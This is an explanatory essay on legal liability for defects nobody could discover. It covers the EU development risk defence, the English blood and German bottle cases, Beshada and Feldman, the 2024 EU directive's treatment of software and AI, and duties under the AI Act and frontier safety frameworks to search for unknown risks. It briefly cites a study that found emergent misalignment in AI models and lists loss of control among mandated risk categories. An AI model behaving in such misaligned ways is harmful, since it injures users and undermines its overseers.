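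In a claim for *negligence*, the patient must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Nobody can guard against a danger they have no way to anticipate, so courts ask whether the harm was *foreseeable*. Broadly, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the maker's position would have anticipated harm of that kind, even without predicting the exact sequence of events. A maker who should have expected wrong keypad entries to cause overdoses probably can't escape liability by pointing out that nobody had predicted key bounce.

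Under *strict liability*, the patient only has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The producer can be liable however careful it was. Many legal systems limit this with a *development risk defence*, under which a producer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

Lawyers also call this the "state of the art" defence, but that phrase can mean either what companies in an industry normally do or the best that anyone knows. A pump maker could follow its industry's normal practice and still be years behind the research.

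### Whose knowledge counts in Europe

The European Community adopted the defence in a 1985 directive, which member states had to put into effect through their own laws. Under Britain's version, the defence depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a producer could avoid liability by showing it had taken its industry's standard precautions.

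In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that a producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge in any industry, regardless of what the producer actually knew. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. The court still dismissed the Commission's case, because the Commission hadn't shown that British judges would interpret their law differently.

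The court left national judges to work out what "accessible" means. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had compared an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. He thought it unrealistic to expect a European producer to know of the second. He also thought a single dissenting scientist could be enough to make a risk foreseeable.

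On this test, a pump maker would have to know about published research on how plastic absorbs drugs, even if no other pump maker had read it. A rival's secret test results presumably wouldn't count. The test is roughly whether anyone knew and the producer could have found out from them.

### A known danger in an unknown place

In 2001, an English judge, Michael Burton, considered the defence in the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from infected blood. About one bag in 100 carried the virus, and for part of the period when these infections occurred, the blood services could not tell which. legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces much of his judgment, in which he called the defence "a very restricted escape route".

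The blood services could not use it. According to the legal newsletter Litigation Letter, both sides accepted that people knew about the virus in blood at all the relevant times. A producer who knows of a defect, or should know of it, and keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it can't identify the defective items.

Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar result in 1995, after a mineral water bottle with a hairline crack exploded. The court accepted that the bottler, which had carried out seven different inspections, could not have detected the crack, but it still rejected the defence. A court in Amsterdam, however, allowed the defence in 1999, after a patient caught HIV from a transfusion. It found the blood defective, but the donor had been infected so recently that no test could detect the infection.

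On the English and German view, the defence covers only unknown types of failure, so a producer can't use it merely because it failed to find a particular instance of a known type. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its image classifier can mislabel slightly altered photographs couldn't use the defence just because it didn't know which ones would be mislabelled. The Amsterdam decision is more favourable to producers, but it leaves patients to bear a risk that the supplier knew about and they probably didn't.

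### The new directive and software

The EU is replacing the 1985 law with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their national laws to comply. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither law, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

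The new directive lists software as a product, including software a business supplies free of charge. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

A producer can still avoid liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. But the relevant time can now extend beyond the day the product went on sale, through the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply software updates still has control.

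Suppose a company launches a pump in 2027 and keeps the ability to update it. In 2030, a laboratory publishes a test that reveals a fault in the software, and in 2031 the fault injures a patient. Under the old law, the company could argue that nobody could have discovered the fault in 2027. The new text refers to what could be discovered at launch "or" while the company controls the product. The "or" leaves some room for argument, but the natural reading is that the company must also keep up with research during that later period.

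The directive also helps injured people who can't examine how a product works. If they present a plausible claim, they can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, they need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The court must then presume that this is true, though the company can try to prove otherwise. This matters for neural networks, since even their developers often can't explain why a network gave a particular answer.

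Whether a defect "could be discovered" is harder to decide when nobody had tried the right experiment. Betley's team needed only existing tools to discover emergent misalignment. If a defect is discoverable whenever existing tools would have revealed it, that failure was discoverable before anyone expected it. That reading would leave very little of the defence, because someone could have found almost any defect by happening to run the right test. It seems more sensible to ask whether existing knowledge gave anyone a reason to run that test, though a court would judge that reason after seeing the result.

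Member states can refuse to allow the defence. They may keep existing rules that make producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones, but these must be limited to specific types of product, justified by the public interest and no stricter than necessary. Burton noted in 2001 that Luxembourg and Finland had excluded the defence, so the same undiscoverable fault could make a producer liable in Finland but not in England.

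Even without the defence, many failures would produce no claim. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, except property and data that people use for work. A malicious answer that hurts nobody wouldn't qualify. People normally lose their right to claim ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, though asbestos can cause disease even later.

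### Asbestos, grey teeth and New Jersey

Asbestos cases gave American judges a chance to go further. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, a 1982 New Jersey case, workers sued companies that had sold asbestos products without warnings. The companies argued that nobody knew, or could have known, that asbestos was dangerous when they sold it, according to an excerpt of the opinion on vLex. The workers disputed this, and a federal judge in Texas had concluded that the industry could be treated as having known of the danger by the mid-1930s.

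The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that the law treats a seller as knowing about a product's danger, even if science couldn't have revealed it at the time, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983). The remaining question was whether a warning would have made the product safer without making it less useful. The court made the companies pay for the harm as if they could have warned of an undiscoverable danger, though it didn't claim that they really could have.

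Two years later, the same court heard the case of Carol Ann Feldman, whose teeth had turned grey. Between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, her father, a doctor, had repeatedly given her an antibiotic called Declomycin, which belongs to a group of drugs called tetracyclines. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) goes through what the maker could have learned, and when:

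- In 1956, a researcher reported that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice.
- In 1959, another reported dark stains on the teeth of 40 out of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses.
- In November 1962, the maker asked the FDA to approve a warning about tooth discolouration for all its tetracyclines.
- In early 1963, the FDA accepted a warning for the other tetracyclines but saw practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin.
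- During 1963, eight doctors complained that Declomycin was staining teeth. The maker added the warning in December.

Feldman's expert thought the company should have started investigating in 1956. The company's expert replied that the early studies involved animals or very high doses, and that nobody could have been sure without proper studies of children whose permanent teeth had come through. Both were reading the same papers, but they disagreed about how much evidence there must be before a company ought to know about a suspected danger.

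The court held that a drug maker must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about from information it could reasonably obtain, including complaints from doctors and patients. It held makers to the standard of an expert in the field, so they must keep up with research and may have to run tests. A maker can't wait for proof of a danger before warning about it, and it may have to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale.

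But the court would not extend *Beshada* to drugs like this one. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," it wrote. The corresponding point in the logic of ignorance is that nobody can name one of their own unknown unknowns. A maker could still usefully say that nobody had studied a drug's effects on children's teeth, but that would be a known unknown.

The judges ordered a new trial because the evidence overwhelmingly showed that the company knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and kept selling the drug without a warning. They limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. It still applies there, and an opinion published by New Jersey Courts in 2020 restated its rule on undiscoverable dangers.

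The rules differ in who has to prove what, as well as in whose knowledge counts.

| Rule | Knowledge that counts | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | What a reasonably careful maker should have known | The injured person |
| *Feldman* | What an expert in the field could reasonably have obtained | The maker must prove that the information wasn't available |
| EU development risk defence | The most advanced accessible knowledge, in any industry | The maker must prove that it could not have revealed the defect |
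| *Beshada*, and EU countries without the defence | None, since the maker is liable even for undiscoverable dangers | Nobody |

The burden of proof can decide a case when the records are poor. The judges in *Feldman* placed that burden on the maker because the maker is the expert and often does the testing itself.

### Who should pay for what nobody could know

The main argument for making producers pay for undiscoverable faults is that somebody has to bear the loss, and a company can spread it among its customers. Suppose such a fault injures ten of the 100,000 people who use a device, at a cost of £500,000 each. The company could cover the £5 million by charging every customer £50 more. Without liability, the ten injured people bear the whole cost, although they couldn't have known about the danger either.

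This works well only if the company can set the price in advance, but it can't calculate the cost of a fault it has never thought of. It could add a margin based on earlier products, as NASA's analysts proposed for missing risks. But if an injury takes 20 years to appear, the company may have to recover the money from later customers, or it may have gone out of business.

The court in *Beshada* also argued that liability would encourage research. The dangers science can discover at a given time depend partly on how much an industry has spent looking for them. If companies escape liability whenever a danger was undiscoverable, an industry that does little research may keep its own dangers undiscoverable for longer. The EU's test reduces this problem by counting research from any field, but some questions, such as how a new drug affects children's teeth, interest hardly anyone except the drug's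 makers.

A company with the defence may have a reason to avoid certain experiments, because a result that revealed a danger would take the defence away. Strict liability without the defence removes that reason. It can affect how soon the science improves, although it can't make anyone find a danger that the science of the day is unable to detect.

Opponents reply that it is unfair to hold a company responsible for something it had no way to prevent. The judges in *Feldman* noted many commentators' criticism of *Beshada* and were especially unwilling to apply it to drugs vital to health. A company that can't estimate its liability may decide not to sell a new treatment that would have helped patients. The 1985 directive allowed the defence in the name of a "fair apportionment of risk" between producers and the people they injure.

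The effect on innovation is uncertain. In a draft of the new directive, the Council of the EU (2024) expected the revised rules to encourage people to adopt new technologies, including AI, partly by giving businesses more legal certainty. People may be more willing to use a product if they know they can claim compensation, but a company developing something very new may still worry more about the claims.

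There is also a practical argument against asking what was knowable. *Beshada* spared juries a confusing dispute over what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Hindsight can also distort such disputes. In Feldman's case, the company's expert can be read as saying that only hindsight revealed the link in 1962, yet the company had proposed a warning that same year.

The case for liability is strong when the producer suspected a danger, or could have come to suspect it from complaints and published studies, and *Feldman* covers that situation. When nobody had reason to suspect a danger, making the producer pay is a form of insurance, and the best reason for it is that injured people would otherwise have none.

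### Duties to look for risks in AI

Liability comes after an injury, but regulators can also require companies to look for risks beforehand. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to identify and analyse "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and use what they learn after release to evaluate other risks that may arise.

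The first list therefore doesn't have to include unforeseeable risks, and later monitoring lets the provider add any it missed. These duties have not started yet. The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, which came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

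Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The code names four risks they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to use a structured process to identify other risks, and to run open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The code goes further than Article 9 because companies have to search for behaviour they can't yet describe.

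Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a *framework*, a document that explains how they manage severe risks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

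Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and didn't define a way to detect new ones.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written promises, which may differ from what companies do, and their scoring involved some judgement. A company could run open-ended tests without promising to, but outsiders can't hold it to tests it never promised. Fines for breaking a framework could make companies more cautious about promising such tests, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

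In the 2023 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, under a heading on seeking out "unknown-unknowns", OpenAI committed to a continual process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version dropped that heading. It describes a general assessment of which capabilities could cause severe harm, and sets conditions that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it formally, including that the company can measure it. Risks that don't yet meet the conditions can go on a list for further research, but only after someone has identified them.
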